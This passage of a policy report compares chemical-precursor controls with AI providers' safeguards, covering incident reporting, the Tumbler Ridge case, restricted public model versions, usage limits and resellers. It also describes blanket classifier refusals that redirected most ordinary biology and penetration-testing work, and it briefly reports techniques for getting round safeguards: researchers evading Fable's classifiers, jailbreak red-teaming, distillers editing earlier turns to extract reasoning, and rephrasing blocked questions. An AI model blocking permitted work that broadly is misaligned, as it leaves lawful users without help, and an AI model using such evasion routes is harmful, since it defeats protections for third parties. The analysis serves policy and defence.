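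Anthropic's position is less clear. Its announcement says that alerts go directly to the customer, but not whether Anthropic also learns of them or can suspend a customer that ignores them. It may well keep some power to act, because its existing safeguards still screen individual requests and its zero-retention agreements have let it keep classifier results for enforcement. Anthropic also limits the risk by choosing who can join. According to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, an organisation must apply and have its eligibility confirmed. This should exclude most front companies, but it doesn't stop a genuine company from neglecting its alerts.

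Splitting the records among customers could create another gap. An attacker might use stolen accounts at two companies and do half of the work through each. If the monitoring system analyses each company's records separately, neither company will see the whole pattern. A provider that held all the records together would have a better chance of connecting the two halves.

Chemical firms also store their own records, but inspectors can demand to see them. No one has an equivalent right to see AI customers' records under either design. A provider could create one by contract, requiring the customer to let an independent auditor read the content behind any serious alert that the customer hasn't resolved within a set time. Regulated firms might accept this if the auditor had the necessary clearance. Several large American banks have already worked with Anthropic on the conditions under which a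 person may look at their data.

Under any contract, the provider should at least learn the category and severity of every alert and whether the customer has dealt with it. For the most serious categories, such as biological weapons, the provider should be able to suspend access before the customer hears about the alert. The provider can do both without reading any prompts, so the customer would give up very little of the privacy it negotiated for.

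## Reporting suspicious use to the authorities

The law usually requires a chemical seller to report a strange order to the authorities if the seller can't find an innocent explanation for it. An AI provider with a similar suspicion about a user can usually decide whether to tell anyone.

### What a chemical seller must report

In the United States, federal drug law (21 U.S.C. 830(b)(1)) requires sellers to report a regulated sale if they believe anything about it may point to illegal use, even if they have no proof.

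According to the Drug Enforcement Administration's *Reporting Regulated Transactions Involving Listed Chemicals*, an August 2023 letter to the trade, a seller must tell the head of its regional DEA office about a suspicious transaction at the earliest practicable opportunity, then file a written report within 15 days. Reports filed online also go to DEA headquarters. In the report, the seller names the parties, the chemical, the quantity and the date, and explains what seemed wrong.

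Reporting a sale doesn't automatically stop it. The seller needs the DEA's approval only if the agency has already warned it about that buyer. Otherwise the seller decides. But it is a crime to supply a listed chemical with reasonable cause to believe that someone will make drugs from it, so a seller that reports a strong suspicion and ships anyway has given prosecutors evidence against itself.

The EU has a stricter deadline for chemicals that people can turn into homemade bombs. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires a seller to report a transaction within 24 hours of considering it suspicious. The seller must give the customer's identity if possible, along with every detail that made the transaction suspicious. The report goes to a national contact point that has to be available day and night, and the European Commission publishes a list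 of these contact points. The seller may refuse the sale but doesn't have to.

The duty also covers attempted purchases, according to a European Parliament summary. This matters because a customer turned away by one shop can try another, and neither shop will know about the other's refusal unless both report it.

### How opioid reporting failed

The best-documented failures of this kind of reporting involve prescription opioids, which American law regulates separately from precursors. Opioid distributors must run a system to detect suspicious orders, and they must report those orders to the DEA.

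Masters Pharmaceutical, whose employees released orders that its own software had put on hold, went to court to get its registration back. In *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (2017), a federal appeals court explained that a distributor must report a suspicious order and must also refuse to ship it unless the distributor investigates and finds that diversion is unlikely. Masters argued that a hold by its software didn't make an order suspicious. The court disagreed, because the software used the same criteria as the regulation. The company therefore had to report a held order unless its employees cleared up the suspicion.

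McKesson, one of the largest American distributors, agreed in 2017 to pay $150 million over similar failures. According to the Justice Department, McKesson handled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs at its Colorado warehouse between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 of them as suspicious. All 16 involved a customer that McKesson had recently dropped, so it lost no business by reporting them.

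Some distributors instead reported too much. They sent the DEA monthly lists of large purchases, which the agency told the industry in 2007 didn't satisfy the rule. The lists often arrived after the drugs had left the warehouse, too late to stop a delivery, and officials still had to work out which large orders were suspicious and which came from busy hospitals.

The DEA also made poor use of the reports it received. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the agency's central database held reports from only a few distributors, because most sent theirs to local offices. Congress had ordered a single national database in 2018.

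Companies had a financial reason to make both mistakes. A distributor could lose a good customer by filing a specific report, but it lost nothing by sending a long list, which let it say that it had told the DEA. A reporting law for AI could have the same effect if it punished companies for failing to report but didn't require their reports to be useful.

### What AI companies must report now

The table compares the two chemical rules with the main duties that apply to AI companies.

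| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Is it about one customer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US listed chemicals | A sale that may lead to illegal use | The DEA | Earliest opportunity, then in writing within 15 days | Yes |
| EU explosives precursors | A suspicious purchase or attempt | National contact point | 24 hours | Yes |
| US law on child abuse material | The provider learns of apparent abuse material | National Center for Missing & Exploited Children | As soon as reasonably possible | Usually |
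| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Rarely |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Rarely |

The American law on child abuse material is the closest to a chemical seller's duty to report. A provider must report apparent abuse material to the national center, a non-profit that passes reports to the police. Providers don't have to look for such material, but a large provider that knowingly fails to report it can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence.

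SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mostly covers failures of the model or of the developer's security. These include stolen weights or a loss of control that leads to injury or death, some cases in which a model deceives its developer, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A user planning to kill one person would not normally trigger any of these provisions.

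The EU AI Act's reporting duty generally starts once an AI system has contributed to serious harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The Digital Services Act, another EU law, is more relevant to individual users. It requires companies that host users' content to tell the police promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The rule was designed for websites and social media, and it is unclear how far it covers private chatbot conversations.

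### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life (DW). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

OpenAI had identified the account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). An automated system found it and passed it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's rule at the time was to report only an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and the company decided that the account didn't meet that standard. Seek Your Sounds reports that one of the company's reasons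 for avoiding over-enforcement is that a visit from the police can be distressing.

Unlike the opioid distributors, which kept supplying customers they should have reported, OpenAI stopped serving this customer. But a ban does little to protect the people a user may want to hurt, and this ban may not have kept her off ChatGPT. After her name became public, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, despite its system for catching banned users who came back.

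Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented the attack. The case is also a poor guide to how often reports would help, because the public learned of this account only after its owner carried out the attack. OpenAI may have banned many people for similar conversations who never hurt anyone. Without knowing how many, nobody can say how many police visits a lower reporting threshold would have caused for each attack it might have stopped.

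### What OpenAI changed

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's response in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O’Leary (2026)). Under its revised criteria, OpenAI can report a user even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. The company also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police and to get better at detecting banned users who return.

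The letter says that OpenAI had begun working with experts on its criteria several months earlier. If the new criteria were in place before February, applying them to accounts OpenAI had already banned might have identified this account in time. The minister later said that OpenAI would review its old cases and report any that met the new standard, but *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company didn't specifically confirm this when BetaKit asked.

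OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, a little over two a day. It gave no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026) and no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). It plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. These would be much more useful if they included how many cases the police found worth pursuing, because the total alone can't show whether OpenAI is referring too few cases or too many.

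At least one report led to an arrest. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which summarises a USA Today story, describes a 25-year-old Florida man who began telling ChatGPT about a breakup in March. His messages soon turned into detailed threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the local sheriff two months of his messages. Officers checked that the woman was safe and found he had also been harassing and threatening her. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation.

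This case was easier than Tumbler Ridge because he had a specific target and gave a deadline for killing her. A company also needs enough people to find such cases in time. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

### What Canada changed

Canada hasn't yet changed its law. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the federal government introduced in June 2026, wouldn't require AI companies to report users to the police. According to *Everything All At Once* (Geist, 2026), if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would instead have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. Companies would also have to publish their criteria for contacting the police, if they have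 any, and the number of reports they make. A review after five years would consider whether to make reporting compulsory.

The bill was still in committee on 5 December, and the committee was due to start on amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

British Columbia's premier called for a national threshold for reports by AI companies, and its attorney general asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI* (2026). In September the province and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California, arguing that the company had a duty to warn the police. California courts have long required therapists to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens,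 but no court has applied such a duty to an AI company, according to Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026).

The province also had trouble finding out what OpenAI knew. The company refused to give it the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The company is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

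### Setting the threshold

OpenAI's old standard was far higher than the one for chemicals, which requires only that a sale may lead to illegal use. Some difference is justified, because an AI report may contain someone's most private thoughts and bring armed police to the home of a person in crisis, while a chemical report contains a few lines from an invoice and may lead to a polite visit from an inspector.

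But imminence is a poor test for a company that may see an attack in its early stages. Eight months passed between OpenAI's ban and the shooting, so a reviewer could have correctly concluded in June that nothing was about to happen. A better test would be how credible and serious the threat is, with imminence determining how quickly the company reports it.

The threshold could also depend on the kind of harm. For violence against individuals, the company might need evidence of real intent, because many people write about violence in anger or in fiction. For serious work on a biological weapon, persistent attempts to get around the safeguards might be enough, because such attempts have fewer innocent explanations and far more people could die.

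### Choosing who receives reports

British Columbia's government says that OpenAI met provincial officials the day after the shooting, at a meeting arranged beforehand, and didn't mention the attacker's account. A day later, OpenAI asked the officials for contact details for the national police. Companies shouldn't have to look for a phone number in an emergency, so governments could give AI companies a single contact point they can reach at all hours, as the EU does for chemical sellers.

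That contact point should be able to send a report to the right specialists. A small-town police officer can check on someone who has threatened a neighbour but probably can't judge whether a series of questions about viruses is dangerous. The contact point should also tell the company what came of each report, or the company won't know whether its threshold is sensible.

### Sharing warnings between companies

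Someone banned by one AI company can open an account with another. This would be harder if every company could see the others' bans, but a shared list could turn one reviewer's mistake into a ban from every major model, and the user might never find out why.

American chemical law offers a more cautious approach. The DEA can notify sellers about a particular buyer, and the sellers then need its approval to complete a sale to that buyer. An authority that received reports from several AI companies could similarly warn the other companies about the most serious cases. Someone outside the companies would have checked the evidence before any warning went out, and the user would have somewhere to appeal.

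### Protecting users' privacy

Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, opposes compulsory reporting. He argues that it would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch their users, and that it would be better to make companies publish their policies. Neilson, of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, doubts that even Bill C-34's milder approach would avoid these problems. In the Epoch Times article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, he argues that the bill's vague duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies to monitor more conversations and send doubtful cases to the police.

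He is probably right about monitoring, because a chatbot can't interrupt a dangerous conversation unless a system checks for one. His argument about the police is weaker. The bill calls for companies to disclose their reporting criteria "if any", so a company could comply by saying it has none. Lawsuits like British Columbia's may create more pressure to report than the bill does.

Compulsory monitoring could also make evidence unusable in US trials. If the government orders a company to search private messages, a court may treat the company as a government agent and exclude what it finds. This is one reason US law requires companies to report the child abuse material they find but does not require them to search for it.

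Governments could also limit what a first report contains. The Florida sheriff received two months of messages, though only the man's side of the conversation. A first report could instead give only the user's identity and the passages that caused concern, including the model's replies. Investigators would have to ask a judge for the rest, unless someone's life was in immediate danger.

### When the provider can't see the user or the content

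These choices are simplest in a consumer app and harder through an API. Suppose a pupil on the homework-help website writes that he is going to bring a gun to school. The model provider sees the threat and perhaps a safety identifier, but only the website's operator can identify the pupil.

The developer may also know that the threat isn't what it seems. A company that screens social media posts, for example, might send a model thousands of threats a day, all written by other people. A provider that reported each one would overwhelm the police with useless reports. The provider should normally ask the developer first, but go straight to the authorities if the danger looks immediate or the developer is the suspect. Developers should have to keep a record of which identifier belongs to which user and answer urgent questions quickly. The EU's chemical rules divide the work in a similar way,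 requiring online marketplaces to report suspicious purchases even though another business supplies the goods.

Under the newer enterprise arrangements, the customer may be the only one who can read what triggered an alert, so the duty to report a dangerous employee should fall mainly on the customer. A hospital or law firm would also know its own confidentiality rules, which often have exceptions for threats to life. If the customer is the suspect, the provider may have only the alert's category and severity rating to report. That is weak evidence, but the authorities could use it to ask a court to order the customer to preserve its records.

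If a provider must report only what it knows about, it can avoid the duty by choosing not to look at users' conversations. The chemical rules offer no solution to this, because a seller always knows at least what it sold and to whom. Legislators could let providers offer private processing only if someone else in the chain can see the content and has a legal duty to report serious threats. This wouldn't work for a person who runs downloaded weights on a home computer, because nobody else sees the conversation.

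## Limiting what the general public can get

Sellers and AI providers can report a customer only once something looks wrong. Chemical laws often limit what the general public can buy, whether or not a buyer seems suspicious. The best-studied example is the American limits on cold medicine sales.

### Cold medicine behind the counter

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant that can also be made into methamphetamine. For years the United States regulated the bulk trade in it, while shoppers could still buy it off pharmacy shelves. Oklahoma restricted retail sales in 2004, and more than 30 states followed by November 2005. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 then set national rules, which took effect during 2006.

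*Retail Sale of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the main limits. The 9-gram monthly limit comes from the Act itself.

| | Bought in a shop | Bought by mail order |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit per buyer | 3.6 g | 3.6 g |
| 30-day limit per buyer | 9 g | 7.5 g |
| Identification | Photo ID at the counter | Copy of a photo ID before the seller ships |
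| Records | Signed logbook, kept for at least two years | Monthly report to the DEA |

In practice, a buyer can get one large box a day and about three a month. The shop must keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, and sell tablets in blister packs with no more than two doses per blister. The packaging hardly delays someone with a cold but slows down anyone unwrapping thousands of tablets. A buyer who lies in the logbook risks up to five years in prison.

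The pharmacist doesn't have to ask why the customer wants the medicine. A shop can't reliably tell a cold sufferer from a drug maker, so the law limits how much either can buy. The law also protects buyers' privacy by letting the shop use the logbook only for compliance or a product recall.

### Fewer laboratories, then more

In 2004, police reported more than 24,000 methamphetamine laboratory incidents, a count that includes dump sites and seized equipment as well as working laboratories. By 2007 the number had fallen to about 7,000, according to *Drug Control* (2013), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Officials attributed most of the drop to the state and federal limits. But the number rose again, to more than 15,000 in 2010.

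One reason was a new production method that needed less pseudoephedrine. The other was "smurfing", in which people each buy the permitted amount and pool it. A box that cost $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100, so organisers could easily pay recruits, who included students and homeless people.

A paper logbook showed a pharmacist only that shop's sales. Some states therefore began to track sales electronically, and most of them joined a shared system, NPLEx, that tells a shop to refuse a sale if the buyer has reached the limit. In 2011 NPLEx covered 11 states, recorded about 15.5 million purchases and blocked about 435,000. Those figures look impressive, but laboratory incidents still rose in the three states that had tracked sales for longest:

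| State | Tracking began | Incidents in 2004 | Incidents in 2007 | Incidents in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 2008 | 622 | 310 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 914 | 114 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 2,369 | 603 | 2,326 |

The tracking systems enforced the limit for each identity, but smurfers could get around it by using more identities. In one Tennessee case, at least eight people used more than 70 false IDs to buy over 664 grams in nine months, and the system blocked only one of their purchases. They hardly needed the false IDs, because eight people buying 9 grams a month under their own names could have collected 648 grams in that time without exceeding the federal limit.

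Officers in Indiana and Tennessee had used earlier systems to find people who bought too much. By stopping anyone from exceeding the limit, NPLEx also made these people harder to pick out.

Oregon went further and required a prescription from July 2006, as did Mississippi from July 2010. GAO estimated that Oregon's rule was associated with a fall of more than 90% in the rate of laboratory incidents, after adjusting for other factors. That estimate should be treated with caution, because two earlier studies had not found a significant fall. Incidents also fell by 94% between 2005 and 2011 in neighbouring Washington, which had no prescription rule. In Mississippi they fell by 66% from their peak, to about 321 in 2011, but federal money for cleaning up laboratories ran out for much of that year, which gave local police less reason to report incidents.

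Prescription rules probably did more than tracking to reduce the number of laboratories, though how much more is uncertain. They also led some buyers to shop in other states. People with Mississippi IDs made more than 172,000 purchases in neighbouring states that used NPLEx, though some of these were no doubt to treat colds. Arkansas and Alabama then changed their laws to stop Mississippi residents from avoiding their own state's prescription rule by buying there.

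### Production moves to Mexico

Restricting cold medicine can reduce the number of methamphetamine laboratories without measurably reducing use of the drug. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) compared states that introduced restrictions at different times. They estimated that the restrictions cut the number of laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. Production fell less because the restrictions affected small laboratories most. They found no evidence that methamphetamine became more expensive, and no significant change in positive drug tests among workers or hospital patients.

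The likely explanation is that users switched to methamphetamine made elsewhere, and DEA evidence shows that imports from Mexico increased at about the same time. Mexico had restricted pseudoephedrine too, but producers there turned to a method that doesn't need it. By 2010 this method accounted for most of the methamphetamine available in the United States, according to *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation*, and supplies rose steeply after 2014. Even the stricter prescription laws don't seem to have changed this. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found that such a law did not affect methamphetamine prices, and concluded that it was unlikely to change use much.

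The retail limits still spared some families harm by reducing the number of home laboratories for a few years. These laboratories catch fire and leave toxic waste, and police reported that they had affected more than 21,000 children between 2002 and 2011. However, the limits do not appear to have reduced methamphetamine use.

### The 1995 action against suppliers

An earlier action against suppliers instead of shoppers had a much larger effect. In mid-1995 the federal government disrupted the supply of ephedrine, a close relative of pseudoephedrine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. The study found no evidence of a substantial drop in property or violent crime.

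The market recovered quickly. The price was back to its original level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests were nearly back to theirs within eighteen. According to The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*, the study used data from California, so the national effect may have been different.

Other precursor controls have had mixed results. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviewed 26 studies covering 37 interventions and judged 14 of the interventions effective. The benefits lasted from a few months to seven years. Most of the studies concerned methamphetamine in the United States, and other events may well have influenced the results of seven studies. The interventions that failed targeted chemicals that producers weren't using, concentrated on small operations,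 or left suppliers free to find new sources and routes.

Retail limits are especially prone to the last two problems. The Czech Republic, where small producers had long dominated the market, also restricted retail sales. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found no clear improvement in health there and a growing role for organised crime. A limit on small purchases can favour producers who do not need to buy from pharmacies.

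### A weaker product for the public

The EU treats consumers differently from businesses in its rules on chemicals that can be used to make homemade bombs. Under Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, members of the public may not buy, possess or use certain chemicals above a set concentration. For hydrogen peroxide, which people use to bleach hair and clean surfaces, the limit is 12%. A country may license individuals to buy it at up to 35%, after checking their need for it, their criminal record and how they would store it. For some other chemicals, including ammonium nitrate with a high nitrogen content, the regulation doesn't allow licences for the public.

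Businesses and farmers may buy the stronger products if they need them for their work. The seller must check the buyer's identity, line of business and intended use, and keep that information for 18 months. Sellers must report a suspicious purchase within 24 hours, whether the buyer is a business, a farmer or a member of the public.

The EU limits the concentration of what the public can buy, so its rule, unlike the American one, doesn't depend on counting purchases. Smurfing is less useful because combining ten people's purchases of weak hydrogen peroxide only produces more weak hydrogen peroxide, although some people may try to concentrate it. A buyer can still evade the rule by posing as a professional, much as Breivik posed as a farmer.

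### One model under two names

An AI company can also sell the public a restricted version of a product that professionals get in full. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, while Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of approved cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

Fable 5 has classifiers that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a competing model. At launch, when a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered it instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos in the rest.

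Fable's safeguards cover the API and enterprise contracts as well as the app, so a large bank without special approval gets the same restricted model as a student. The channels handle flagged requests differently, though. According to the newsletter Natural20, the API blocks them by default, and developers have to set up the switch to another model themselves. An app user might therefore get a weaker answer to a request that would be blocked in a small software firm's product.

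Approval also doesn't remove every safeguard. Anthropic planned to give approved biologists a version that lifts the biology and chemistry restrictions but keeps the cybersecurity ones. This resembles a licence for one chemical, and it limits the damage if the company approves the wrong person.

Anthropic has changed the public version's limits several times:

| Date in 2026 | Change to the public version |
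|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with almost all biology requests redirected |
| 12 June | US export controls lead Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a stricter cybersecurity classifier |
| 7 August | A new classifier cuts biology redirections by about 85% |
| 31 August | Fable 5.1 may look for software flaws, but not write code to exploit them |

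The export controls followed a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. The government ordered Anthropic to keep the models from foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A rule that depends on who the customer is can therefore shut down a whole service if the provider hasn't already collected the information needed to apply it.

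The new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. For that task, the restriction on Fable had the same weakness as the limits on cold medicine, because people could get what they wanted elsewhere. Restricting the public version is much more useful for abilities that no other available model has.

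Tests of the safeguards at launch were encouraging. In more than 1,000 hours, outside testers paid to find weaknesses didn't discover a universal jailbreak, meaning a prompt that unlocks a whole range of forbidden tasks, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one. These tests measure how hard the limits are to get around, not how much harm they prevent. Counts of redirected requests don't measure prevented harm either, just as NPLEx's count of blocked sales reached the hundreds of thousands while the number of laboratories grew.

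The two-version arrangement has lasted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still describes the Fable models as the way to offer similar capabilities to the public, with limits in risky areas.

### Telling users about a restriction

At launch, Fable 5 also had a limit on requests about building highly capable AI, and Anthropic didn't tell users when it applied. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball calling this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon changed the limit so that the model either refuses or passes the request to a weaker model, and tells the user which.

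If a provider deliberately weakens an answer without telling the user, an honest researcher may trust it and waste weeks on it. A pharmacy customer, by contrast, knows when the shop has refused a sale. Attackers can use a notice to learn which wording triggers the classifier, but providers can make it less useful to them by naming only the general subject of the restriction and by examining accounts that trigger the classifier repeatedly.

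### Age rules

Other consumer defaults, such as ChatGPT's extra safeguards for teenagers, protect the user instead of third parties. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to remind known minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

These rules suit a consumer app best, since an API provider seldom knows who the end user is. An age check doesn't stop an adult who wants to write malware, so a provider shouldn't count it as a safeguard against misuse.

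A provider that estimates age will sometimes treat an adult as a child, and that adult needs a way to correct the mistake. If the correction involves an identity document, the pseudoephedrine logbook is a good model for handling the information. The provider should use the document only to confirm the user's age, not for advertising or any other purpose.

### When quantity matters

A gram limit on cold tablet sales can work because a single packet makes very little methamphetamine. One AI answer may be enough to cause harm, so a provider can't just limit dangerous answers to 20 a day. It has to check the content of each request, as Fable's classifiers do.

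Most limits on how much people can use a consumer app weren't designed for safety. Before Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic had linked its restrictions on subscribers to high demand and limited computing capacity. When it did return, several subscription plans let users put up to half of their weekly allowance toward it and then pay for more, which a criminal could do as easily as anyone else.

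Quantity matters for some kinds of harm, such as long-running fraud. An influence campaign needs many posts from apparently different people, and an attacker who uses AI agents to search hundreds of networks for weaknesses needs a lot of computing time. In each case, a daily limit would make the work slower or more expensive.

Distillation is the clearest case for limiting how many answers each account can get, because one answer is almost worthless for training a competing model. But Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that distillers often use thousands of fake accounts, much as smurfing splits a large precursor purchase among many buyers. In a hypothetical case where a distiller wants 5 million answers and each account can get 500 a day, 1,000 accounts would finish the job in ten days. The limit works only if the provider can link the accounts, for example through shared payment cards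 or similar requests.

Anthropic has also made each account less useful to distillers. Distillers had extracted the model's reasoning by editing its earlier turns in a conversation while keeping the record of its reasoning. With Fable 5.1, new API accounts can no longer do this. Like a blister pack, the restriction makes bulk processing harder, while most ordinary users never notice it.

Counting can also help limit access to dangerous information if the provider counts risky requests. If an account makes many risky cybersecurity or biology requests, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on all of that account's requests to certain models, including requests about other subjects. Recent activity in the company's coding tool can trigger these checks in ChatGPT. The checks make it harder to keep rephrasing a forbidden question until one version gets through, but they can't help if the first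 attempt succeeds.

A low limit for everyone would restrict many harmless heavy users. It would be better to start new accounts with a modest allowance and raise it as they build a history of normal use. American precursor law similarly allows mail-order customers, whom the seller never meets, a smaller monthly amount than customers in a shop.

Someone who talks to a chatbot for eight hours a day may become isolated even if no single answer is harmful. For this kind of harm, a limit on time makes more sense than a classifier that checks each message separately. Character.AI, which makes chatbots with fictional personalities, began limiting users under 18 to two hours of open-ended conversation a day in late 2025, then ended such conversations for them altogether.

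### The cost to lawful users

Every limit on what the public can get mainly affects people who have done nothing wrong. In *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience*, Finlay, Stoecker and Cunningham (2015) tried to measure this burden in dollars by analysing 1,561 people's choices between hypothetical cold medicines with different prices and restrictions. On average, respondents would accept sale behind the counter only if a box cost $9.68 less, and a prescription requirement only if it cost $14.17 less. Having to show identification made no significant difference to their choices.

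The researchers calculated that nationwide restrictions would cost lawful buyers about $550 million a year if the medicines were sold behind the counter, or $810 million if they required a prescription. They used a DEA estimate that drug makers obtained 19.5% of retail sales. The totals are rough because the choices were hypothetical and respondents seemed to prefer medicines with a purchase limit, an odd result that suggests some misunderstood the question. But even a much lower cost would be substantial for a policy that moved production abroad.

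Nobody has published a comparable estimate for restrictions on AI models. Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions understates the problem for some people because it averages over all Fable users, including those who only wanted help with a spreadsheet. At launch, almost every work question from a biologist would have gone to the weaker model. Fable's rules greatly inconvenience a few professions, whereas the cold-medicine rules slightly inconvenience millions of people.

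The fallback to another model reduces this burden. Opus 4.8 was a strong model, so a researcher who lost access to Fable for one question could often still get a useful answer. Shoppers who want to avoid the pharmacy counter can also buy a substitute, phenylephrine, but it may work no better than a placebo when swallowed.

Anthropic launched Fable with very broad limits because it would otherwise have had to delay the model for weeks or months while it improved the classifiers. This was reasonable as a temporary measure. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the August update let through many more everyday questions, such as how to interpret a laboratory result, while still redirecting virology, toxicology and the design of new molecules. Patients and nurses got Fable's help back within two months, without proving who they were.

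Better classifiers will help less for professionals whose work resembles misuse. Fable 5.1's changes cut cybersecurity interventions in Anthropic's coding tool by about 60% per session, but the model still redirects penetration testing, which honest security firms do every day. These customers need a way to apply for the fuller version. They also can't adjust the safeguards, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) points out, so a sudden change by Anthropic may interrupt their work. A provider could reduce this disruption by announcing planned changes in advance and publishing how often each classifier flags harmless requests in each of the professions it affects most.

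## Resellers, cloud platforms and brokers

Purchase limits and identity checks work best when the seller deals directly with the person who will use the product, but many sales go through intermediaries. A chemical may pass through a broker, a distributor and a shop before it reaches its user, and a request to an AI model may pass through several companies before it reaches the provider's machines.

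### Why controls weaken at each resale

Resale hides the warning signs that sellers look for. A manufacturer might sell 20 tonnes of solvent a month to a distributor with 400 customers. If one small customer triples its orders, the distributor can see the change, but the manufacturer can't, because the total barely changes. A large order from the distributor isn't a warning sign either, since distributors normally buy in bulk.

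Businesses in a supply chain also tend to leave the checking of buyers to each other, as Taminco did with its sales agent in Mexico. A manufacturer may assume that a registered distributor vets its buyers, while the distributor assumes that a buyer with proper paperwork is genuine.

A determined buyer can also try one distributor after another. If 190 of 200 distributors check their customers carefully, the trade has a good record overall, but a buyer they turn away only has to find one of the other ten. Adding more careful distributors doesn't help much while the careless ones stay in business.

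### Brokers, front companies and marketplaces

A broker brings a buyer and a supplier together without holding the goods, so an inspector has no stock to compare with the broker's records. EU law therefore requires brokers of category 1 drug precursors to hold a licence, even if the chemicals never enter the EU. American law requires brokers based in the United States to notify the DEA before many deals between two foreign countries. Neither law covers brokers based outside its own territory.

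Front companies help traffickers by giving sellers a plausible customer to put on the invoice. *Mexican cartels*, an investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories, found a possible network of companies supplying precursors to the Sinaloa cartel. The journalists' test also indicated that Chinese manufacturers were deliberately getting around the law to send fentanyl precursors to Mexico.

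An online marketplace is another kind of intermediary that doesn't hold the goods. The EU's rules on explosives precursors require marketplaces to report suspicious purchases and help their sellers comply. A marketplace can notice a buyer who orders small amounts from many sellers, none of whom would see anything odd. It loses that advantage if the buyer and seller meet on the site and then arrange the deal and payment privately.

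### Reuters' test purchases

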